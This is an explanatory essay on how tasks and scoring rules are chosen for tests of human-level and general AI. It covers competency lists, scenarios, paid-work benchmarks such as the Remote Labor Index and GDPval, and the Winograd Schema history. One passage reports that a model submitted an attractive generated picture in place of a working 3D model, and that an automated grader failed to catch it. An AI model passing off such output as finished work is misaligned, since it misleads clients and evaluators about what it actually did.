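# Choosing benchmark tasks and assessments for human-level and general AI without strong theoretical constraints

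## The problem: no theory says what to test

A human-level artificial intelligence (HLAI) is a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do, about as well as they can. It could, for example, keep a firm's accounts and learn Portuguese from a textbook. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine competent across many different kinds of task, including new ones. After learning chess, it could learn a newly invented board game from the rulebook. Many writers use the two terms for the same goal. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) combine them in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* and aim for systems with the broad range of general intelligence found in humans. They contrast such systems with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not readily apply its skill to anything else without substantial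 reprogramming by people.

People disagree about whether such a machine already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "For me personally, I do think we're there." As the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so their claims cannot be checked.

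Checking means giving the machine a task, which is a goal to reach in some environment, such as crossing a room without hitting the furniture. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. One example is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition on which the model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8%. An illustrative task is one that somebody proposes as an example of what only a human-level or general system could do. The best known is the coffee test, which Adams and colleagues based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

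A formal assessment uses an explicit rule or formula to turn performance into a score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes a simple one by Hendrycks and colleagues, which grades a system on ten broad abilities, such as working memory and mathematics, and takes the arithmetic mean. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 58%. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence is a far more abstract measure that averages a system's reward over all computable environments.

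Testing for "human-level" AI also requires choosing which people and abilities to measure against. People differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that performing "at the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues made the sensible choice to use a well-educated individual as the standard and leave out motor skills.

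### What a theory would supply

*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) compares AI with aeronautics. Engineers who want a plane to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours use physics to derive requirements for the aircraft. They then run simulations with different wind speeds, air pressures or runway lengths. Because they understand how wind speed affects a plane, a result at one wind speed helps them predict results at others.

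AI has no accepted theory of how tasks relate to one another, so a researcher who knows how well a program plays Go cannot use that to predict how well it will answer questions about a contract. Thórisson and colleagues complain that researchers mostly select tasks ad hoc, with no deep understanding of how different tasks are related.

Designers of tests for general intelligence lack a theoretical constraint, meaning a result from an accepted theory that rules some tasks, weights or measures in and others out. A strong constraint would leave them little to decide. When engineers test a plane, for example, physics implies that they should vary the crosswind and not the colour of the seats, whatever their hunches. No accepted theory settles whether a test of general intelligence should include a poetry task, or whether that task should count double.

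Laird, Wray and colleagues argued in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, a report on a 2008 workshop, that no single task or domain defines human-level intelligence, so an evaluation has to look at breadth. But they had no way to measure how diverse a set of tasks is. Without one, evaluators can't tell whether ten tasks test ten different things or the same thing ten times.

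Thórisson and colleagues expect any attempt to agree on a standard battery of tests for the whole field to fail. No one test could both suit every AI system and separate every pair of them, and any fixed battery would go out of date while developers built specialists to beat it. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, call the search for such a battery futile. The objection about suiting every system has weakened since 2016, because a language model can now attempt almost any test that can be written as text. The objection about going out of date has held up well, since benchmark developers keep having to replace benchmarks that models have saturated. With a theory of tasks, researchers could give two systems different tests and still compare them, much as one can compare runners on different courses if one knows how hills affect their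 times.

Thórisson and colleagues sketch how this might work for physical tasks, using a toy car. It has a mass of 2, starts at position 2 on a frictionless surface with 10 joules of fuel, and must pass position 10 within five seconds with fuel left over. The controlling program sees only the position and sets only the power, between 0 and 10 joules a second. Newtonian mechanics determines the result of each power setting. At full power the car passes the mark at 2.863 seconds, but its fuel runs out after one second, so it fails. At 0.15 joules a second it has 8.52 joules left but takes 9.865 seconds, which is too long. One can work out from the same equations that a steady 1.2 joules a second meets both conditions: the car arrives at about 4.9 seconds with some 4 joules left. An evaluator could then add friction, wind or a hill and calculate the effect on the task before any machine attempted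 it.

A task theory would need a very large number of variables just to describe washing the dishes, and Thórisson and colleagues say that no full theory exists yet. They deliberately limit it to the task, its environment and the machine's body, and leave out the mind. Even a finished task theory would therefore compare dishwashing with driving in time, energy and precision without establishing that either requires intelligence. That would also take a theory of intelligence, and they saw little prospect of a unifying one because researchers disagree about which components a system must have to count as intelligent.

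The nearest thing to a working substitute for a theory is empirical. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate individual test questions on 18 scales of demand, including logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and then estimate a model's ability on the same scales. For example, suppose there are only four scales, and a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 while a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system would be expected to fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2. Across 15 language models and 63 tasks, predictions from these ratings were better than those of black-box methods, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to the predictor.

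That partly answers the 2016 complaint, since it relates tasks to each other well enough to predict results. But it doesn't provide the theoretical constraint needed here. Zhou and colleagues took their scales from work on human psychology, animal cognition and AI, and they trace the psychological constructs back to everyday words such as "smart". The ratings describe what a question demands, but how much each demand should count towards general intelligence is still an open question.

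Proposals for measuring AGI tend to leave open which tasks a test should include. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind defined six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, they did not specify which tasks to use, or how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one. Their lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, called finding the right tasks "an active area of research". Adams and colleagues built their test scenarios around a list of human competencies, but found that cognitive science gave them no adequate guidance for making the list complete, and called their own approach intuitive. Ordinary benchmarks often have no firmer basis. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks either used a contested definition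 of what they measured or had no definition at all. This puts their construct validity (the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure) in doubt.

### One task, several, all, or the ability to learn them

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, divides evaluations into four groups by the tasks they use. The first group uses a single task, and researchers have proposed theorem proving, games and conversation for this since the field's early days. The second uses several tasks and often combines the results into a total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is a current proposal of this kind, but it produces a profile instead of a total. It proposes testing a system on a broad suite of cognitive tasks, collecting human results on the same tasks, and comparing the system's strengths and weaknesses with people's. The third group, which includes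 universal intelligence, covers all the tasks a system could solve, at least in theory. The fourth evaluates the meta-level ability to acquire skills of any kind.

Wang favours the meta-level. Let S(t) be a system's problem-solving score at time t. Wang calls this score skill and thinks its slope, S′(t), is closer to what people mean by intelligence. A conventional program returns to the same initial state after every run, so S(t) is constant and S′(t) is zero, however high the score. A system that keeps learning from experience has a positive slope.

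All four options require the designer to choose. A designer who uses one task has to pick it, and one who uses several also has to decide how much each counts. Even a plain average involves this decision, since it gives the same weight to all ten abilities in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. An evaluation over all tasks needs a rule that favours some of them, because infinitely many tasks cannot all count equally towards a finite total. The ability to learn can be observed only when a system learns particular things, so the designer has to choose those too. Wang accepts that any practical test has to use concrete problems, that the selection of problems biases the result, and that each test therefore adds evidence without being conclusive.

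Wang also separates comparing from measuring. If we can properly measure a property, we can compare any two things that have it. But being able to compare things doesn't mean we can measure them, because the comparison may work only for some pairs, or there may be no natural unit. If system A does better than system B on every task anyone cares about, A is ahead, and we can see that without a number. If system C does better than B at proofs but worse at planning, neither is ahead until somebody decides how much each skill counts, and a single overall score has that decision built into it. The most Wang would allow as a machine "IQ" is a rank, the percentage of comparable systems that a given system beats, which would change whenever the set of competitors did. He thinks no common measurement is meaningful between systems whose builders mean very different things by intelligence.

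### Necessary and sufficient tests

An alternative to measuring degrees of intelligence is to look for a test that a system either passes or fails. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, give two conditions for judging such a test. A test is necessary if every intelligent system passes it, so a system that fails is not intelligent. It is sufficient if every system that passes it is intelligent. A test that meets neither condition cannot show on its own whether a system is intelligent.

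Doing well on human mental tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to be intelligent. Psychometric AI, a research programme that Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed in 2003, counts a system as intelligent if and only if it does well on all established and validated tests of intelligence and mental ability, including tests of artistic creativity and mechanical ability. Besold and colleagues reply that some people, such as Stephen Hawking, score poorly on some of these tests, so doing well on all of them is not necessary. They also show that a good IQ score is not sufficient by pointing to a program that Sanghi and Dowe described in 2003, which was built only to score well on IQ tests and could not do well at other tasks.

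The program is a counterexample to IQ tests and Hawking to the wider battery, which leaves open whether some battery in between could avoid both problems. Besold and colleagues doubt that adding or removing tests will produce one. Adding tests to exclude the specialist program means that some intelligent people will fail too, while removing tests so that those people can pass also makes it easier for the program to pass.

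### The central question

Both counterexamples rely on intuition, which here means a judgement about a case or a principle that does not come from a theory or a measurement. Readers simply judge that Hawking was intelligent and that the IQ program was not.

People who draw up lists of tasks openly rely on intuition, such as the sense that making coffee in a stranger's kitchen requires general intelligence but adding up a column of figures does not. A formula makes the scoring mechanical, but someone still has to decide whether to accept the formula. For evaluations based on a general principle, such as rationality or optimality, Wang regards the main issue as whether the principle is valid and applicable. No accepted theory of intelligence settles this, so in practice people read the definition and ask themselves whether it captures what they meant by intelligence.

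Without a theory to guide them, people rely on intuition both to pick tasks and to approve formal measures. Someone might dismiss the coffee test because hunches about tasks are unreliable, then adopt a formula because it looks right. Someone else might dismiss the formula as armchair philosophy but trust a list of tasks that look hard. Both positions seem inconsistent, because they reject intuition in one place and rely on it in the other.

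## Picking tasks: competency lists, scenarios and paid work

In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to plan a route to AGI and had to decide what to test along the way. The roadmap that Adams and colleagues later published is useful because they recorded each step of that decision, including the steps they could not justify.

### The AGI Roadmap

They started from conditions that any good test should meet, adapted slightly from John Laird and Robert Wray. Eight of these describe the environment, the tasks and the agent. The environment is complex, with diverse objects that interact and have an internal structure. It is also dynamic and open, so the agent can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events. Regularities that matter to the task appear at several time scales, and other agents affect how well the system does. Tasks can be complex, diverse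 and novel. The interactions between agent, environment and tasks are complex but limited. The agent has limited computing resources and exists continuously over a long period. A crossword fails most of these conditions because nothing in it changes, no other agent acts on it, and it takes no more than an hour.

Laird and Wray also listed twelve requirements for a system's architecture, the built-in machinery it uses for every task. The first two are that the system must keep a fixed structure for all tasks and must realise a symbol system. The next seven concern knowledge. The system must represent and use knowledge tied to particular senses, large and diverse bodies of knowledge, knowledge at different levels of generality, "diverse levels of knowledge", beliefs that do not depend on what it currently perceives, layered knowledge of how to control its own behaviour, and knowledge about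 its own thinking. Finally, it must be able to deliberate briefly or at length, learn in many different ways, and learn step by step while it works. Adams and colleagues changed only the first requirement. Their roadmap lets a system restructure itself for new tasks, as long as no one has to reprogram it.

The eight characteristics narrow down the tasks, but the twelve requirements constrain how the machine is built. The requirement for a symbol system in particular comes from one school of AI, whose founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, held that general intelligence needs one. If a neural network did every task on a list and its builders could find no symbol system inside it, most people would probably conclude that the requirement was wrong.

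Adams and colleagues next listed human competencies in 14 areas: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (moving and using tools), reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modelling oneself and others, building and creation, and quantitative skills. Each area has subareas. Memory, for example, covers working, episodic, implicit, semantic and procedural memory. It made sense to write the list before the tasks, because people who start from a test environment tend to include only the competencies it makes easy to test, which would exclude touch if the environment were a text-only simulator.

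Adams and colleagues called their list "an intuitive approach for thinking about task generation", and one of their examples also relies on intuition. Soon after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, they wrote that they would hesitate to call even a vastly better question-answerer human-level if it could not create new concepts when a situation called for them. Many readers will agree, but the example contains no theory or measurement to persuade those who don't.

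The final step was to turn competencies into scenarios. A scenario combines tasks, an environment and assumptions about how the system interacts with it. The roadmap has seven:

- **General video-game learning.** The system learns a wide range of games, including some its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and a controller.
- **Preschool learning.** A robot or a virtual character plays with blocks, talks and acts out roles, and takes versions of the tests psychologists give to young children.
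- **Reading comprehension.** The system works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the children's assessments.
- **Story or scene comprehension.** It watches a cartoon or a play and retells it in words, or turns a story into another form, such as a film sequence.
- **School learning.** It attends a real high-school class as a figure on a screen and learns from the same textbook as the other students.
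- **The Wozniak test.** This is the coffee test.
- **Human-level AGI in Nilsson's sense.** The system can learn any of the jobs that people do for pay. Adams and colleagues give this one no description of its own and place it at the end of their map.

For each scenario, researchers would write tasks that together cover all 14 areas. One preschool task tests whether a system understands other minds. Ben puts a ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. The system has to say where Sam will think the ball is.

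Adams and colleagues also suggested a rough scale for progress. Performing well in several scenarios, on tasks covering 25% of the competency areas, would be interesting progress for a system. Covering 50% would be very substantial progress, and at 90% its creators could say they were almost there. The scale gives emotion the same weight as reasoning, and they offer no argument for that. They thought that neither their competency list nor the Laird and Wray criteria were likely to be necessary or sufficient.

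They also saw that a developer could satisfy a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a program that identifies each task and runs a specialised program for it. They answered that many of the competencies involve learning, so the specialised programs would have to learn a great deal. That makes the trick harder, but a large enough collection of narrow learners could still pass.

### What became of two scenarios

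By late 2026, AI systems had made a lot of progress on the video-game scenario. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But players had been writing about that game for years, so these wins are weak evidence that the models could learn an unknown game. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the roadmap's scenario because it tests how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments (DeepLearning.AI, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*). GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

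AI is still weak at fast games. Adams and colleagues wanted the range of games to include shooters such as *Doom* and *Half-Life*. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety, in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, still counted playtesting a real-time game among the jobs that a skilled person does quickly and AI cannot do.

Models now read well beyond the level of the roadmap's grade-school reading scenario. On APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, the top model scores 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Work with documents such as merger agreements requires more than the ability to follow a children's chapter book. The reading scenario did include one harder role, the "text critic", who judges an author's purpose and checks a text for fairness and misinformation. That role would be harder to score, because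 researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a good judgement.

### What a test result can support

Even a complete success in one scenario would support only a limited conclusion. Laird and colleagues distinguish four kinds of claim that an evaluation of a whole system can back up:

1. A system can achieve some behaviour or ability related to human-level intelligence. This is normally a claim of sufficiency: the design is enough to produce the behaviour, though other designs might do so too.
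2. A change to a system lets it solve more problems or behave better. Their example is Soar, a long-running program for modelling general cognition, which became more robust and learned better between versions 7 and 8.
3. One system differs from another in what it can solve or how well.
4. A system behaves like a human along some relevant dimension.

Each of these is a hypothesis about cause and effect. The experimenter varies one thing, such as a component, the amount of knowledge or the number of objects in the environment, and measures another, such as solution time or how well the system performs when a task changes.

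The four claims do not include the claim that a machine has human-level intelligence. The closest is similarity to humans, which holds only along a dimension that somebody has chosen. Establishing human-level intelligence would require combining many dimensions, using a list of tasks and weights that nobody has been able to derive.

Laird and colleagues also warn that good behaviour may come from clever engineering of the content that programmers put in, in which case it reveals little about the system itself. As one remedy, they suggest measuring how much extra knowledge, training or re-engineering a system needs to reach a given level on a new task. Training data raises the same problem today, because a high score on a law task could reflect general ability or thousands of similar documents in that data.

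### Letting the economy supply the list

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, had already proposed a way to avoid drawing up a list. In a 2005 article that Adams and colleagues quote, he wrote that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. He wanted engineers to reach that goal by building "educable" systems, which start with limited built-in abilities and can learn any of the thousands of jobs that people can learn, rather than by automating one job after another. Adams and colleagues treat the coffee test as a special case of Nilsson's proposal.

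Nilsson's list looks less arbitrary than the roadmap's because no AI researcher wrote it. Employers and customers decided which tasks were worth paying for, regardless of whether those tasks seemed to need intelligence. The list is also very long, which makes it harder to cover with a collection of specialized systems. Its tasks can be weighted too, because economists know roughly how many people do each job and what they earn.

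OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, see two problems with that definition. Some tasks that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. And a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, which law or ethics may prevent even when it could do the work. Nilsson's wording avoids the second problem, because he asks only whether machines *could* do the work, but the first remains, because some difficult work is unpaid, such as a parent settling a quarrel between two children.

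The list also changes as machines improve. Offices once paid people to do arithmetic all day, but those jobs disappeared when calculating machines became cheap. At any time, the economy tends to pay people for what machines can't yet do cheaply. Anyone using Nilsson's test therefore has to fix a year for the list, or a machine could keep taking over jobs and never reach "most".

### Two samples of paid work

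Nobody can test an AI system on all the work in an economy, so benchmark builders use a sample of tasks. Two of the best-known benchmarks of this kind are OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale.

OpenAI started with nine sectors that contribute heavily to US GDP, then chose 44 occupations within them that had high total wages and mostly digital work. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals graded the results by comparing a model's output with a human's, without knowing which was which.

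Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* builds its benchmark from actual freelance projects. It collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. Each has the client's brief, the input files and the work that the freelancer delivered. The projects include 3D models, architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. For each project, three human reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

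In both cases, researchers chose the tasks from a pool of paid work. The RLI covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes physical labour, work that takes a long time to evaluate (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that involves talking to clients (such as tutoring). Scale AI says it chose freelance work because it gives the clearest view of what agents can do on their own. That is a sensible reason for a benchmark builder, but it means the paid work was selected partly for how easy it is to test.

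Deciding to use paid work doesn't determine how to weight the projects, either. The automation rate counts every project equally, so a $20 logo matters as much as a $2,000 building design. Scale Labs also reports "dollars earned", which weights each project by its price.

The two benchmarks can be compared for one generation of models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which a language model judges pairs of outputs and each system gets a chess-style rating. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* gives the ratings for three models from mid-2026, and the Center for AI Safety gives their automation rates.

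| Model | GDPval-AA rating | RLI automation rate | RLI projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1932 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 6.3% | 15 |

GDPval-AA and the RLI rank the models in the same order, but the gaps between the models differ. Under the usual Elo formula, a system that leads by *d* points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its comparisons. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 42 points on GDPval-AA, so it should win about 56% of their comparisons, yet it completes almost twice as many projects on the RLI. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 121 points on GDPval-AA, enough to win about 67% of comparisons, but completes only five more projects on the RLI.

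The choice of tasks may not explain all of this. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project and the other two $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The grading differs too. The center built an automated judge for the RLI and found that it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human reviewers gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. One cause was that the judge could not operate professional software well enough to catch fakes. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed. The judge still ranked the models well overall, so an automated grader may be good enough to determine which system is ahead, but it is much less reliable for measuring how close any of them is to a human professional.

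That second question is the one that matters for human-level AI. We can't answer it with a GDPval-AA rating, which only compares systems with one another, but we can with the RLI, at least for its own sample of projects. The RLI pass rate has risen quickly, though partly because of better tools and larger budgets. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in 2025. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic showing that by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, Opus 5.5 about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

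The same models score very differently on other samples of paid work. Opus 5.5 scores 21.3% on the RLI but 73.5% on Mercor's banking, law and consulting tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on 11 tasks from the work of staff at the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research. GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average, three times its RLI score. Part of that difference comes from the scoring rule, because Epoch gives credit for partial success, while a client on the RLI either accepts the work or doesn't. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch used an all-or-nothing standard, none of six models, including those two, did the work as well as Epoch expects of an employee.

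Accurately reported results can support the claim that the models of late 2026 do a fifth, two thirds or three quarters of professional work, or that they fail to replace a single employee. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the tasks in GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents are well defined and fairly self-contained. Real jobs include working out what the task is, so even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not show that a machine could do all the work of a profession.

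Benchmarks based on paid work can select tasks in different ways. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), the analysts at SemiAnalysis say they think selecting by share of GDP is a mistake, and they cite GDPval as an example. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models pay for themselves. Their own benchmark, introduced in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), therefore covers 11 fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark was released. This choice of fields makes sense for investors, but the benchmark would be an odd test of *general* intelligence because it deliberately leaves out ordinary work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026)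 uses more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations, limited to those a language model could attempt in text.

Nilsson's proposal draws tasks from paid work. Real clients commissioned the RLI projects, so nobody can dismiss them as puzzles that researchers invented to suit their machines. But somebody still has to judge by intuition which part of the economy represents the whole. The economy's weights are also a poor guide to difficulty. On the RLI, a model's success rate does not fall as the time a human needed goes up. Models finish in minutes some coding jobs that take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a trained musician does quickly.

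### Why "Levels of AGI" left the tasks open

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, knew of most of these difficulties when they defined their levels in 2023. The levels have two dimensions, performance and generality. They define performance by percentile. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches that level. For this dimension, they leave open which tasks to include, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory.

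They considered choosing the tasks immensely complex and thought it should involve people from many organisations and disciplines, which one company's paper could not provide. They also argue that nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, so any fixed list would be incomplete. They propose a "living benchmark" with a procedure for generating and agreeing on new tasks. They hesitate to set a pass mark, but expect it to be very high and below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent and still fail at many things.

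They do offer a rule for showing that a system is not an AGI at some level, which is to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Passing the benchmark is less conclusive. If a system passes most of it, including new tasks that testers have added, people can treat the system as general for practical purposes, because any undiscovered failures are probably too unusual to matter. That is reasonable, but it works only if testers look for failures in the right places, and they have no theory for identifying those places.

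A Competent AGI must reach the level of the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks. Opus 5.5 scores well over 50% on Mercor's tasks but about 20% on the RLI. Neither benchmark measures percentiles, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the same model could qualify under one list of tasks and fall far short under another.

Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value in real life, but they do not require physical ones, so a system could fail the coffee test and still count as an AGI. Adams and colleagues took a different view in the roadmap, where they regarded that test as the equivalent of a Turing test for machines with bodies. Both groups had thought carefully about the problem, and no accepted theory could have shown that either was wrong.

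### Values in the choice of tasks

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues that when theory doesn't decide which tasks to choose, our values partly do. The paper starts from the observation that "intelligence" is a thick concept, a term that describes and evaluates at once. Calling someone open-minded, for example, describes how they tend to behave and also praises them for it. "Intelligent" works the same way, so deciding which abilities count as intelligence also involves deciding which abilities deserve praise.

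Their second step is that researchers build AI to score well on benchmarks, and high scores attract funding. There are too many possible tasks to test them all, perhaps infinitely many, so benchmark builders have to pick the abilities they want to encourage. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li say that nobody can make that choice without some view of which kinds of AI are worth having. Brandon Rohrer, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, had earlier written in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that a benchmark implies a goal, and that it is easy to pick a benchmark that doesn't match people's real goal. For example, a company that judged itself only by its number of injuries could get a perfect score by doing no work. Rohrer also admitted that researchers may be tempted to recommend benchmarks on which their own systems are likely to do well.

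Values guide the choice of questions in every science, but an astronomer who studies comets because she likes them still finds out facts about comets. The same seems true of a single task, since whether a program solved a given set of equations doesn't depend on anyone's values. An overall score does depend on values, because someone has to decide how much each task counts, and no experiment can show which weighting is correct. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in understanding people, while system B scores 60 and 65. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 62.5. If understanding people counts double, B leads by about 63 to 57.

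Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think that benchmark builders should state and defend their purposes, without concluding that people should give up on benchmarks. They point to the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) as an example. An earlier benchmark, SuperGLUE, averaged scores on eight language tasks into a single measure of progress towards "general-purpose" understanding of English. HELM's builders chose tasks to represent socially important uses of language models and measured each in several ways. They described their tasks and metrics as contested, said what was missing, and planned to revise the selection.

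This is a good reply when people want to know whether a system suits a purpose. The RLI is meant to track the automation of remote freelance work, so it can leave out plumbing without any theory of intelligence, and critics can check whether its sample fits that aim. The reply works less well for the claim that a machine has reached human-level intelligence, because people who make that claim usually don't mean to limit it to one benchmark's purpose. They could instead make a much smaller claim that anyone could test, such as that a system is at human level for freelance design work. Or they could keep the large claim and ask a broad group of people to agree on the tasks, as Morris and colleagues suggest. Such a group might well produce a fairer list than a single company would, but its members would still be relying on their sense of which tasks need general intelligence, and they could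 all be wrong about the same task.

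## How well intuition has picked out tasks that need intelligence

People who choose test tasks by intuition usually reason that if a person needs intelligence to do a task, a machine that does it must be intelligent too. This follows only if the task can't be done without intelligence, which watching people do it can't establish. Anyone who relies on this argument is assuming that engineers won't find another method, but engineers have already found one for several of these tasks.

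### Chess

Claude Shannon published a plan for a chess program in 1950. He observed that people generally believe skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon went further in 1958, writing that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

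They believed this because, by Shannon's estimate, a game of chess can go in about 10^120 ways, far too many for any computer to examine. It seemed that a strong program would have to recognise the few moves worth considering, as strong players do. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would not be purely a chess player, because it would need general intelligence.

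In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. It used 480 specialised chips to examine 100 to 200 million positions a second. It scored the positions at the end of each line of play with a formula that covered some 8,000 features, such as how exposed a king was. It then chose the move with the best outcome, assuming its opponent would also play well. Chess masters helped prepare its openings, and for endings with five or fewer pieces it could look up the result in a table.

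Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but it could not play draughts or tell a beginner in plain English why a move was bad. IBM's engineers adjusted the program between games, and one of them had to move the pieces for it. It would score low on a measure that averages performance over many environments.

Hofstadter's prediction was wrong, and chess is not a sufficient test of general intelligence. It isn't a necessary one either, since most people play chess badly or not at all, and this doesn't make them less intelligent.

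### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, wanted a test based on something that nearly everyone does without effort. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the history of the test he proposed. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped Levesque develop the test, so they were writing about the failure of their own idea.

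A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known one begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. A reader seems to need to know how objects fit into containers to get both right.

Levesque's rules excluded pairs with an easier solution. In one rejected pair, women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or, in the other version, carcinogenic. Pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic, so a program could answer by matching each adjective to the noun it can describe. In another, a racecar passed a school bus because "it" was going fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so a program could answer by counting which words appear together.

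The pairing also nearly guaranteed that a program could not approach the human score of about 95% without using the word that changes between the two sentences. Examiners would pick one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chose the noun nearest to the pronoun would be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so its expected score would be exactly 50%, the same as for guessing. The same is true of any rule that ignores the changed word.

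The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge assumed that a program would need common sense to use the word that differs between the two sentences in a pair, but pairing the sentences doesn't guarantee this. In one pair, a tree crashed through a roof, and someone had to get "it" repaired or removed. A program could choose the roof for "repaired" simply because people often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that simple word associations like this were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set.

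At first the test looked very hard. Six systems entered its only competition, in 2016, and the best got 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his co-workers reached 72.5% on the standard set, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. Both teams took language models trained on huge amounts of text and trained them further on similar pronoun problems. Roughly speaking, such a model tries "the trophy" and "the suitcase" in place of the pronoun and picks the more probable sentence.

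Kocijan and colleagues concluded that these systems had solved the schemas without acquiring reliable common sense. They cite experiments in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues tightened the scoring and removed leftover clues, and the models' results dropped considerably. The schemas also covered less than their designers had hoped. Only one dealt with what somebody believes about another person's beliefs, and none dealt with ethical questions such as how to share out scarce goods. Davis could write roughly three good schemas an hour, which kept the collection small. The designers considered asking systems to explain their answers but dropped the idea because they had no clear way to grade an explanation.

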